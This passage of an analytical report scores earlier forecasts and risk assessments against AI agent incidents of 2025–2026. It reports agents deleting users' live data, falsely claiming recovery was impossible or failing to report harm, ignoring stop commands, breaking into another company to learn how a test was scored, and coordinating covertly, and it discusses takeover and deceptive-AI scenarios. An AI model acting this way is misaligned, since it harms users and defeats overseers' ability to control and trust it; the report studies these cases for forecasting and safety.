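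Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a useful question. A concerned person gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and the earlier event a 20% chance. The person's estimate for the catastrophe falls to 6.2% if the earlier event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. The estimate therefore has a 20% chance of falling by 18.8 percentage points and an 80% chance of rising by 4.7, so the average size of the change is 7.5 points.

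Suppose the same person had considered whether an agent would delete a company's live data by 2030. The person might have put this at 95% and thought it had little bearing on the risk of extinction. Their estimate of that risk might become 25.2% if the deletion happened and 21.2% if it did not, an average change of only 0.4 points. Researchers with a few hours of each participant's time would be right to leave this question out.

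However, this argument applies only to questions about whether a small harm will happen at all. Forecasters in 2023 could have disagreed about whether the first serious incidents would be simple mistakes or cases of agents knowingly breaking rules, and the answer could have mattered to both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics were typically unmoved by theoretical arguments but would change their views after real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The superforecasters in the study by McCaslin and colleagues also found questions about concrete harm informative. Such questions made up 20% of the set from interviews but only 7% of the comparison set from two forecasting platforms. The platforms' questions also tended to use high thresholds.

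Nobody asked these panels whether anything would go wrong before a catastrophe, so it would be unfair to score them as if they had predicted that nothing would. Their forecasts are scored "not stated" for the kind, source and timing of the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and received usable answers from 421 people. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions. Four concerned OpenAI's ratings of the risk its own models posed before it added safeguards, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Respondents estimated the probability that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a higher rating than it had given its o1-preview model.

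Epoch AI published the median forecasts and the outcomes.

| Risk | Rise in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Most of the error comes from the question about the chemical and biological rating, which the organisers had trouble deciding. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025 and dropped persuasion from it. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark both the persuasion question and the chemical and biological question as ambiguous, but they later settled the second as Yes. Without the chemical and biological question,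 the average would be 0.14. How well the respondents did therefore depends heavily on whether "high" meant the same thing under the two systems.

According to Epoch AI, respondents underestimated how much models would help non-experts with biological threats. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting dangerous capabilities, so the question was partly about what the company would disclose.

A higher cybersecurity rating means that a model could be more useful in an attack, but none of these ratings measures actual harm. OpenAI's autonomy and cybersecurity ratings had both risen before it changed its rating system in April 2025, three months before Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live data. The agent needed no hacking skill because it already had the credentials. The ratings are more relevant to intrusions such as the campaign against about 30 organisations in September 2025, but a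 forecast of a rating does not predict the victims, the attacker or the date.

The respondents were unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Yet they underestimated how good models would become at hacking. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. Part of the error was the fault of the organisers, who gave the best existing score as 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

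Survey respondents also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure, which explains some of the difference. Revenue is a crude measure of use and covers chatbots as well as agents, but a forecaster who expected half as much use would probably have expected fewer accidents too.

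Some of these forecasts were made after 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* divides 413 ranked forecasters into 138 who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and 275 who answered afterwards. At least a third of the answers date from 2024. Some of the 275 may have answered in the last days of December, and the rest answered in January 2025. The overall medians combine all the answers. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who placed third overall, registered answers on December 13, 2024. Cotra later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts of OpenAI's ratings had turned out fine, but the revenue forecast was far too low.

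### BlackBerry's poll

In 2023 BlackBerry, which sold security software, published a poll in which IT managers expected a successful cyberattack credited to ChatGPT within a year. Unlike the academic studies, the poll concerned a fairly small harm in the near future. But BlackBerry stood to gain from the result, since customers who fear new attacks buy more protection. The managers had a weaker incentive to predict an attack, because expecting one helps justify a security budget.

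The share of people who expect an event is also not its probability, so a Brier score calculated from that share would be meaningless. If every manager in a poll thought an attack had a 55% chance of happening, all of them could say they expected one, and a headline could report 100%.

As a forecast about agents, the poll was right about the source of harm, because people did direct AI agents to break into organisations. It was partly right about the kind of harm, since the first such intrusions on record used Claude Code rather than ChatGPT. The timing was wrong, because Anthropic did not report the extortion of at least 17 organisations until August 2025. On a looser reading, any successful fraud that used an email written by ChatGPT would count. Such a fraud could easily have happened within the year, but it would not have been an agent incident, because the criminal would have sent the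 email.

### The panels of 2026

Two large expert studies from 2026 asked very different questions from earlier surveys. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey the institute conducted from May 19 to June 10, 2026, which asked for the probability that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

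When the threshold was 50 deaths instead of 800 million, superforecasters were no longer more sceptical than experts. The main disagreement in the earlier studies seems to be about the largest disasters rather than about whether AI will do serious harm. Rosenberg and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023. When they asked about a wider set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

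Experts and superforecasters both put the chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the medians gives an overall probability by 2031 of about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. None of the first agent incidents comes near the threshold, so we cannot use them to check these forecasts.

The expected source of harm changed more. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, ahead of military systems and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. They therefore expected accidents to be among the main sources of harm, which fits the incident catalogues. But the Replit and PocketOS data losses had already happened by the time of the survey, so this expectation came partly from experience.

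The other study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They could therefore forecast small harms as well as large ones. One of the risks was attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI systems, which would cover prompt injection.

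MIT's main finding is still about the most severe outcomes. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The scale also measures how severe a risk could become rather than how often it causes harm. Like the platforms' high-threshold questions, it may therefore not distinguish experts who expect many small incidents from those who expect few.

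The two studies are hard to reconcile. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. LEAP's experts put the chance of a much smaller disaster at about 16% by 2031. The risks on MIT's list overlap, which would lower the 85%. MIT's list also includes gradual and intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms, while LEAP's question requires an event. MIT reports averages, which a few very high answers can raise, and LEAP reports medians.

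In the one LEAP question with no threshold, experts forecast the total losses that cybercrime victims would report to the FBI. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion for 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A forecaster who expects many small losses gives a different answer from one who expects few, and the FBI's annual figures will show who was closer. But the total includes every kind of online fraud, most of which doesn't require an AI agent, and it leaves out accidents like the one at PocketOS.

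## Scenarios and dated predictions by individuals

Between 2020 and 2024, several people published stories about the future or lists of predictions for the coming year. Unlike survey respondents, who can answer only what the organisers ask, they chose their own subjects and could have described an agent that deletes a database. They were often good at predicting what AI would be able to do, but most wrote little about the damage it would cause.

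### Good on capability, brief on accidents

The best known of these stories is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, published in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on to 2026. He knew of no equally detailed scenario that was clearly more plausible, but he expected events to diverge from his quickly.

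In the first year of the story, people dream of an assistant that can compare prices and buy a USB stick, or build a personal website after getting access to the user's files. Such assistants work by 2026, when they do "various serious economic tasks" and order toothpaste on request. Access to money and files later allowed real agents to do damage, but no assistant in the story buys the wrong thing or wipes a disk.

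Kokotajlo covered failures in one short paragraph of his predictions for 2024. He predicted that AIs would "just make dumb mistakes" and occasionally pursue a goal nobody wanted, so obviously that people would quickly correct it. His example was a chatbot that learns to stall because its developers rewarded long conversations. He expected no obvious warning shots because the AIs wouldn't deceive anyone cleverly. He reasoned that a single pass through the model was like a snap judgement, and that when developers had a model write notes to itself between passes, it got distracted and eventually produced gibberish. This is a fair description of Auto-GPT, which appeared two years after he wrote it.

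In the story, researchers in 2025 set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery. Some AIs press a "kill all humans" button, but few people are shocked, because other contrived situations produce the opposite behaviour. This forecasts the results of laboratory tests rather than harm. The chapter on 2026 is mostly about propaganda and what chatbots claim to feel.

In February 2025 a reader graded the predictions for 2022 to 2024, using the rubric that Arb had used for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

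| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column is a recount, because the grader's totals of 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong would leave two of the 35 predictions unaccounted for. With 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for an ambiguous one, the recounted average is 1.34 rather than the 1.43 the grader reported. Asimov averaged 0.82, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. Kokotajlo's share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

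Very few of the 35 items can concern harm by agents, because the essay has only that one paragraph on the subject for the three years. At least one item does predict that AIs would not deceive people cleverly. The items that most impressed the grader were about revenue, the size of new models and the computing power used for the largest training run. The score is therefore good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where the technology was going, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether he foresaw accidents.

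Kokotajlo described one harm at length, which was propaganda. In his story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship have split the internet into ideological territories by 2026. When Collier (2026) asked him about this in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said he had "basically missed this", although he thought the effect might be larger than anyone can measure. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed three exceptions. Two were wrong dates, for American chip controls and for an AI that could play the board game Diplomacy. The third was propaganda, the only exception that concerned a harm.

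Kokotajlo also told Collier that he had correctly predicted that agents would use computers and browse the web in 2025. This is slightly generous, because in the essay a system plays Diplomacy in 2025 and useful assistants arrive in 2026. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, so his forecast was about a year late, which is still impressive for 2021. The interview hardly touches on accidents.

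The 2024 paragraph is marked "not stated" for the kind of agent harm, because "dumb mistakes" could mean anything. It is right about the source, since it attributes the harm to the AI's own errors. It is also right about the timing, but only because an agent broke Buck Shlegeris's computer in the autumn of 2024. The first data loss that an agent's maker confirmed came in July 2025.

Lists of yearly predictions contain even less about agent harm. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own forecasts and collects all of them in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The editions of 2020 to 2024 made 45 predictions, none about harm by an agent. The closest was a 2023 prediction that a media company would be investigated for misusing generative AI in the 2024 American election. The first prediction of a cyberattack that agents might drive appears in the 2025 edition. Because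 the collection includes every prediction, the absence of agent harm before then can't be the result of selective recall.

*2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2025) collects a less systematic sample of individuals' forecasts. Six were made in 2023 or 2024 about 2025, and all six concern what AI would be able to do or how developers would train it. The sample also includes a forecast about a serious incident, but Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, made it in 2025. He expected AI to become capable that year of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor graded this "likely false", although a capability can exist before it harms anyone.

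### Reaching a goal by a route nobody intended

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, came closer to describing what agents later did. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), he defined a hack as a clever way of exploiting a system that the system's designers did not intend. Tax loopholes are an example, since the people who use them follow the rules while defeating their purpose. He expected people to tell AIs to find hacks, and he also expected AIs to find them inadvertently while pursuing other goals. He considered the inadvertent hacks more dangerous because people might never notice them.

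Schneier's argument starts from the fact that nobody can state a goal completely. A person who asks for coffee does not need to add that it should not be snatched from a stranger. An AI lacks the background knowledge that people share, considers kinds of solutions that a person would not, and takes one that satisfies the goal as written. One programmer rewarded a robot vacuum for not hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because there were no sensors on the back. Schneier also cited Volkswagen, whose engineers had programmed cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. He argued that an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same trick without any concept of cheating.

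The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument well. OpenAI's agents had a precise goal, to retrieve a piece of hidden text, and they broke into another company to learn how the test was scored. The break-in also fits Schneier's prediction that AI hacks would come first where a computer can represent the rules and check the result, since the agents were taking a hacking test scored by a program. He expected this because vaguer human systems are hard to model.

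Schneier thought the first place to look would be finance, where someone might give an AI market data, the law and the goal of maximum legal profit. He was wrong about what would come first, because the first known cases of agents breaking in without orders involved software and other companies. Lobstar Wilde's $441,000 transfer was a financial loss, but a wrong unit probably caused it, rather than a loophole. Schneier also said that some financial hacks might be beyond human comprehension, so nobody would know about them, and no record of incidents could refute that claim.

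Schneier was also wrong about the most serious case when he wrote that an AI would not realise it was hacking. OpenAI's agents knew they were doing something wrong, and so did Claude Opus 4.7 in at least some of its runs. His account fits ordinary accidents better, since the agents in the ROGUE-AI replications mostly seem to have missed the danger. Better information about the situation should help an agent that has missed a danger, but it may not help one that has seen the danger and continues.

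His worry about unnoticed hacks has some support. Anthropic found its break-ins only by reviewing old test runs, and two of the victims had not noticed anything.

Schneier wrote that entirely autonomous cyberattacks were years away and that financial hacks were not "very far off". Neither prediction is specific enough to score. His only numerical timeline was a guess that AIs would routinely beat human teams at hacking contests in less than a decade, which is a prediction about capability rather than harm.

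Holden Karnofsky described a similar mechanism in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published in January 2023. He called the story his default picture of what would happen if people paid little attention to the risks, but thought its details were very unlikely to match the future. Midway through the story, companies tell AIs to make money, and some of the AIs find security flaws and steal from other people's bank accounts. Others fake data to make their new algorithms look better. Later, a group of AIs robs a bank after other AIs inside the bank switch off its security. The AIs had been coordinating in a code that people could hardly read.

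If we treat Karnofsky's story of AIs stealing from bank accounts as a forecast, he was right about the source of the harm, because nobody orders the AIs to steal. He was partly right about the kind of harm. Agents did break into a company and obtain credentials, but they were looking for clues about a test rather than money. The 1,200 agents that communicated through folder names in OpenAI's package store also resemble the AIs that rob banks in his story. He gave no dates, but he placed the robberies late in the story, shortly before AIs take control of the world.

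His story has no accident like Replit's. It moves directly from customer-service chatbots that give false information about products to AIs that steal money and help with research as much as a top scientist. Data loss, the most common realised harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, would come between these stages.

### Would developers fix the problems?

Kokotajlo and Karnofsky both expected developers to respond to early misbehaviour by training it away. Kokotajlo expected this to be quick and easy, at least in 2024. Karnofsky was more worried. In his story, each round of training reduces the number of observed incidents, and executives cite the decline as proof of safety. But the number would also fall if the AIs had only become better at not getting caught. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping for years.

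Some errors, such as the one behind Lobstar Wilde's transfer, may have disappeared, but agents still delete data. Replit's safeguards did not protect PocketOS or Bruno Lemos, whose live data other agents deleted in 2026.

The two stories probably missed this because they treat misbehaviour as a fault in the model, which one developer can correct for everyone. Much of the real damage also depended on what the agent could access, such as a live database or test settings that pointed to it. Each company that uses agents has to correct those settings itself.

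No chart shows incidents falling either. Incidents without an attacker rose steeply in the ROGUE-AI catalogue in 2026, but wider use of agents could explain the rise, so it does not show that training failed.

Little evidence so far supports Karnofsky's fear that AIs would learn to hide their misbehaviour. Only a few of METR's cases involve serious attempts at concealment. However, somebody detected all of these cases, so they can't show how often AIs have hidden misbehaviour successfully.

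### Rob Toews's prediction for 2025

Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, made a more specific prediction in his Forbes column in December 2024. He wrote that concerns about AI safety were still "entirely theoretical", since nobody had reported a real incident, and that this would change in 2025. The text of his prediction appears on the page of the Manifold market *The first real AI safety incident will occur*.

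By a safety incident he meant an AI behaving in misaligned ways outside human control, which excludes biased decisions and surveillance. An AI might secretly copy itself to another server, or deliberately do badly on a test to avoid stricter scrutiny. He thought the incident would most likely not hurt anyone, and that people would probably catch it before it did real harm.

A year later, Toews (2025) marked this prediction wrong in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. He considered the campaign in which hackers used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, but did not count it because the hackers had set the goals and the AI had done what they wanted. His grade is correct by his own definition.

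He did not discuss Replit, which is a harder case. The agent broke an explicit code freeze, so it certainly acted against its user's instructions. But nothing suggests that it had a goal of its own, and its task seemed to need a change to the database. Someone who defined a safety incident as an AI doing serious damage against orders would have marked the prediction right. One trader on the Manifold page had anticipated this problem and wanted to bet the price down to 20%, but only if the criteria were stricter than Toews's own judgement. Under the rules his verdict is final, so the market should resolve No. The April 2025 price of 48% then scores 0.23, barely better than a constant forecast of 50%.

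The Hugging Face break-in fits his definition much better. It came a little over six months after his deadline, so he was partly right about the timing. He was right about the source, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. He was partly right about the kind of incident, since the agents got out of their test environment but did not copy themselves to another server to survive. He was wrong to expect people to stop the incident before it did any real harm. If evaluation agents don't count, no confirmed case matches his prediction and he was wrong about the timing.

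Radical Ventures' *10 AI predictions for 2025* also lists Toews's forecast that web agents would go mainstream. He marked this wrong too, because the products were not reliable enough for everyday use. He marked five of the ten predictions right. One was that AI laboratories would shift towards building applications, and he named coding as the first great success. Agents spread quickly in 2025 among programmers rather than shoppers, and the first confirmed data loss came from a coding agent.

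Several people expected AIs to copy themselves, but this has not happened in any known incident. In *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, Steinhardt (2023) imagined four disasters involving a hypothetical AI of 2030. In one, an AI that copies itself brings down the world's digital infrastructure with a cyberattack. Another involves engineered pathogens. Each scenario is unlikely and set years ahead, so they are warnings rather than forecasts and are not scored here. The 2026 edition of the State of AI Report predicted that within a year a deployed agent would copy itself out of its environment and keep running after the original was shut down, and that prediction is still open.

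The table gives the marks with evaluation agents included, then the effect of leaving them out.

| Forecast | Kind | Source | Timing | Without evaluation agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: AIs make dumb mistakes in 2024 | Not stated | Right | Right | No change |
| Schneier: AIs hack systems without being told to | Right | Right | Not stated | No confirmed case yet |
| Schneier: finance is the first place this happens | Wrong | Right | Not stated | No confirmed case yet |
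| Karnofsky: AIs break into bank accounts and steal | Partly right | Right | Not stated | No confirmed case yet |
| Toews: first real safety incident in 2025 | Partly right | Right | Partly right | Timing wrong |

The correct answers in the source column are less impressive than they look, because Schneier, Karnofsky and Toews were writing about AIs that pursue goals in unwanted ways and so were bound to leave out attackers. Agents that went beyond their task to reach a goal caused only 10 of the 72 realised harms in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. Far more came from agents that acted on the wrong target or took a drastic step without approval, and these harms are closer to Kokotajlo's "dumb mistakes".

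### Would small failures come before large ones?

Before 2025, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether AI would fail visibly in small ways before it caused a catastrophe. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, early arguments about AI safety often assumed that it would not, and that the situation would go quite quickly from seeming fine to being lost.

In the months after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers argued online about whether AI systems would give a warning shot. Evan Hubinger, who works on deceptive AI, thought a warning shot involving deception was unlikely. He defined a warning shot as a deployed model causing obvious harm in the real world, so deception in a laboratory test would not count. He argued that if developers failed to notice that their first advanced system was deceptive, they would deploy it widely, and the deployed systems could coordinate and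 turn on people all at once.

A defender of this view distinguished between the abilities to take over the world, to deceive, and to judge whether a takeover would work. The defender argued that if AIs became good at deception and judgement first, they would not try to take over until they were likely to succeed. There would then be no failed attempt to learn from, even if all three abilities improved gradually. The defender compared this to a mutiny, where the captain sees no small, failed attempts because the sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win.

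The main critic replied that people deceive each other over small things all the time, without waiting until they can take over the world, and saw no reason why AIs would be different. For example, an AI might trick a chief executive into giving it the company's money. The critic then gave a probability for each level of severity, assuming that AI ability would not jump suddenly and that developers had not already solved the problem.

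| Severity | Critic's example | Probability | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to trust | An assistant pretends that it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% | The Replit deletion, if deception isn't required |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% | The Hugging Face break-in, if evaluation agents count |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI secretly blows up an enemy building | 60% | None |
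| A failed attempt to take over the world | None given | 20% | None |

These forecasts have no deadline, so the last two could still come true, and it is too early to calculate a Brier score. The first two look accurate. Few other forecasts from before 2025 gave probabilities for small and medium harms as well as catastrophes.

A third possibility was that there would be no time for warnings. Kokotajlo explained in a later note on his essay that the story stops in 2026 because AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. Karnofsky, whose story is full of warning signs, also thought progress might be too fast for many of them to appear.

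It is not yet known whether small failures come before large ones, because there has been no large one. But agents deleted databases, sent money to strangers and broke into companies while people were still firmly in control, which refutes the idea that nothing would visibly go wrong first. These incidents do not refute Hubinger's narrower claim, because most of the harm came from mistakes rather than deception, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not deployed.

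People may also fail to recognise a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several were wasted because even experts disagreed about what was happening. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that an effective warning has to come early enough to act on, make an impression, happen suddenly and be at least partly unexpected. Database deletions don't fit this description well. They are sudden, but they happen one at a time and each usually affects one company, so people can get used to them.

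The Hugging Face break-in is also some evidence against the mutiny argument. OpenAI's agents knew the attack was outside their task and expected someone or something to check their transcripts, yet they did not wait for a safer moment. A defender could reply that they had no reason to wait, because they wanted only a good result in a test that would soon end. The argument is about AIs whose goals last long enough to make waiting worthwhile, and none of the known incidents clearly involves such an AI.

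## Risk assessments by researchers, companies and governments

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers, companies and governments published long lists of the harms that AI could cause. Most give no probabilities or dates, so the main test is whether they included the harms that agents later caused and gave the right source for each. The source matters because a company would protect its data from thieves differently than from its own agent's mistakes.

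### Two DeepMind papers about text

*Alignment of Language Agents*, a 2021 paper by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied systems that could only write. It contrasted these "language agents" with "delegate agents", which act on a person's behalf and are what this report calls AI agents. The team thought that other researchers had neglected text-only systems because they assumed that words could do little damage.

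Their explanation starts with a designer who fails to specify correctly what the system should do. The mistake can lie in the training data, the training method or a failure to plan for unfamiliar situations. They expected four problems to follow: deception, manipulation, harmful content and objective gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. In one of their examples, a program was rewarded for successful negotiation but was not required to use human language. It developed a way of negotiating that worked against earlier versions of itself but that people could not understand.

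Objective gaming most closely matches what happened. OpenAI's evaluation agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how their test was scored. But Kenton and colleagues put deception, manipulation and harmful content first in their conclusions and objective gaming last, because most of the evidence for it came from delegate agents. This order made sense for systems that only wrote text, but it became a poor guide once developers gave language models tools, which made them delegates.

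Kenton and colleagues feared that a text-only system might start to act by persuading a human gatekeeper to give it free use of the internet or control of machinery. In practice, developers connected models to browsers, databases and wallets without any persuasion from the models, because this made them more useful. When OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet in July 2026, the agents reached it through software flaws rather than by talking to anyone.

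Their definition of deception is unusually precise, and it affects how to score them. An AI deceives a person if three conditions hold:

1. The person notices something the AI communicates, or notices nothing because the AI withholds it.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the AI and would be appropriate if the apparent message were true.
3. The message is false.

An AI can deceive without intending to, since "benefit" can simply mean a better score on the goal it was trained for. A false statement that brings no benefit is an error. By this standard, the Replit agent's false claim that Jason Lemkin could not restore his database was probably an error. Gemini 3.5 Flash's frequent failure to report the harm it had done in the ROGUE-AI replications is more likely to be deception, because a user who thinks a task went well will probably rate the agent more highly. But nobody has shown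 that such ratings taught the model not to report harm, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Later in 2021, a larger DeepMind team published a broader list in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The paper described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harm from users treating a chatbot as human, and wider social and environmental damage. It labelled each risk "observed" if it had already appeared and "anticipated" if its likelihood needed more study.

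They classed all four malicious uses as "anticipated": cheaper disinformation, fraud, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and surveillance. Their invented example of a cyberattack was a user asking for a virus to break into the computers of the Panama Canal Authority. They expected coding tools to need less and less human help. They gave no date but excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away, which suggests they thought this risk might come fairly soon.

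The first known intrusions in which a person directed an AI agent came to light in August 2025, more than three and a half years after Weidinger and colleagues' paper. The researchers correctly anticipated the harm and its source, but they pictured a model that writes code for a criminal to use, whereas Claude Code also helped carry out the intrusions.

They were also right that private data would leak, but they worried that a model would repeat private information from its training data or infer it, and they suggested removing such information before training. Agents have instead disclosed data that their users gave them access to, which cleaner training data would not have prevented. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite coding agents that posted companies' internal screenshots to public code repositories through employees' accounts.

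None of the 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues listed involves an agent deleting its user's files or paying the wrong person. Calling this a failed forecast would be harsh, because they excluded risks that depend on a specific application. They also finished their analysis in the summer of 2021 and warned that they had probably missed risks that would become visible only with time.

The omission still matters because others built on the list. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing risk classifications, used a 2022 version of the list as the starting point for its own classification, partly because that version was among the most cited. Agreement between lists is weaker evidence than it seems when many of them derive from the same one.

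### Assessments of systems that act

By 2023, researchers could examine Auto-GPT and ChatGPT's plug-ins, which connected the chatbot to email and other services. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoided a sharp line between agents and other programs. They wrote that a system is more of an agent the more it has of four traits:

- It can reach a goal without being told how.
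- Its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- It behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective.
- It makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

Their example was a literature review. A person with a search engine chooses the search terms, reads the papers and decides which ones matter. A more agentic system receives only the topic and does all three steps itself, and its user may have no way to say which papers are relevant.

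The first two traits describe the conditions for the Replit accident well. Lemkin's agent chose its own way to carry out a task, and its commands took effect without anyone approving them. But Chan and colleagues saw agency as "distinct from mistakes or bugs" and concentrated on slower and larger harms. They warned that many small automated decisions might add up to serious damage, as when a single rent-setting program may have helped push up rents across the United States. People might also hand over so many decisions that they could no longer govern themselves, or power might become concentrated among software companies and their investors.

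These predictions can't be tested against the incident catalogues, which record events with a date and usually a victim. A gradual shift of power has neither, so its absence from the catalogues is not evidence for or against what Chan and colleagues predicted.

They came closer to what later happened when they discussed harms that were still hard to identify. These included reward hacking, another name for objective gaming, and the pursuit of instrumental goals, such as money or power, which help with almost any other goal. They worried about systems that would manipulate or threaten people without being told to. As evidence, they cited an experiment in which more training by trial and error made a language model more likely to express a wish for wealth or to argue against being switched off. They noted that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

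The Hugging Face agents did pursue an instrumental goal. They collected credentials and took control of machines to help with a test. As far as anyone knows, they had no other use for the machines, so their goal was much more limited than the ones that worried Chan and colleagues.

Their most successful prediction was that companies would adopt agents that kept failing. They considered the objection that companies would not, and replied that hype, investment and competition would outweigh the failures. They expected developers to overcome the remaining limitations or ignore them in "the pressure to deploy". Companies did keep giving coding agents access to live databases, even after the Replit incident had made the danger well known.

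OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, from December 2023, consists mainly of recommendations, including that a person approve an agent's high-stakes actions, that software monitor the agent and that people always be able to stop it. Recommending a safeguard implies a forecast of what will go wrong without it, and each of these three has a matching case. Lobstar Wilde made its mistaken transfer without needing anyone's approval. Summer Yue's email assistant ignored her commands to stop. In July 2026, more than two years after recommending monitoring, OpenAI was not running its own monitors during the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

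Experiments support the advice about approval. Wang, Alam and colleagues added safeguards to some of their rebuilt incidents, and when a user had to confirm the agent's actions, none of the five models caused harm. However, a program played the user and approved only what the task required. A real person who sees fifty requests a day will probably approve some without reading them. Written rules were much less effective. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, 39 of 50 agents that could not finish their task posted on a shared message board, although their instructions forbade them to message other agents.

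Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses assistants that plan and carry out actions for a user, which are close to the systems that later caused harm. It has chapters on safety, malicious uses, privacy, trust and about ten other subjects. It covers so many topics that a passage fitting a later incident is easy to find, so any single match is weak evidence of foresight.

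Most early work on agents focused on whether the software would do what its user wanted. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, also covers how an agent affects third parties. It mentions legal scholars who wanted developers to limit harms such as defamation by agents. Something close to this harm happened to Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an agent accused of prejudice in a blog post in February 2026. The article appeared a year before the post, but a few weeks too late to count as a forecast from 2020 to 2024.

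### The UK government on hacking by 2025

*Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is easier to score than the research papers because it has a deadline and a scale of probabilities. The UK government (2023) published it on October 25, with a longer discussion paper, to inform its AI Safety Summit. The annex draws on intelligence assessments as well as published research.

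The scale gives each verbal expression a range of probabilities. The last two columns of the table show the Brier score for the midpoint of each range (lower is better).

| Expression | Probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
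| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 0.001 | 0.95 |

The scale helps because "unlikely" on its own could mean 5% to one reader and 40% to another. The ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who puts the chance of an event at 38% has to round up or down.

The government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". The deadline is unclear. "By 2025" could mean by the start or the end of that year, and another passage refers to the next 18 months, which would run to about April 2025.

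The forecast was right on all three readings. In the September 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations, an agent did most of the work, but people still chose the targets. If "unlikely" is taken to mean 30%, the forecast scores 0.09. "Highly unlikely" would have scored better, but "unlikely" seems wiser because the campaign came fairly close to full automation.

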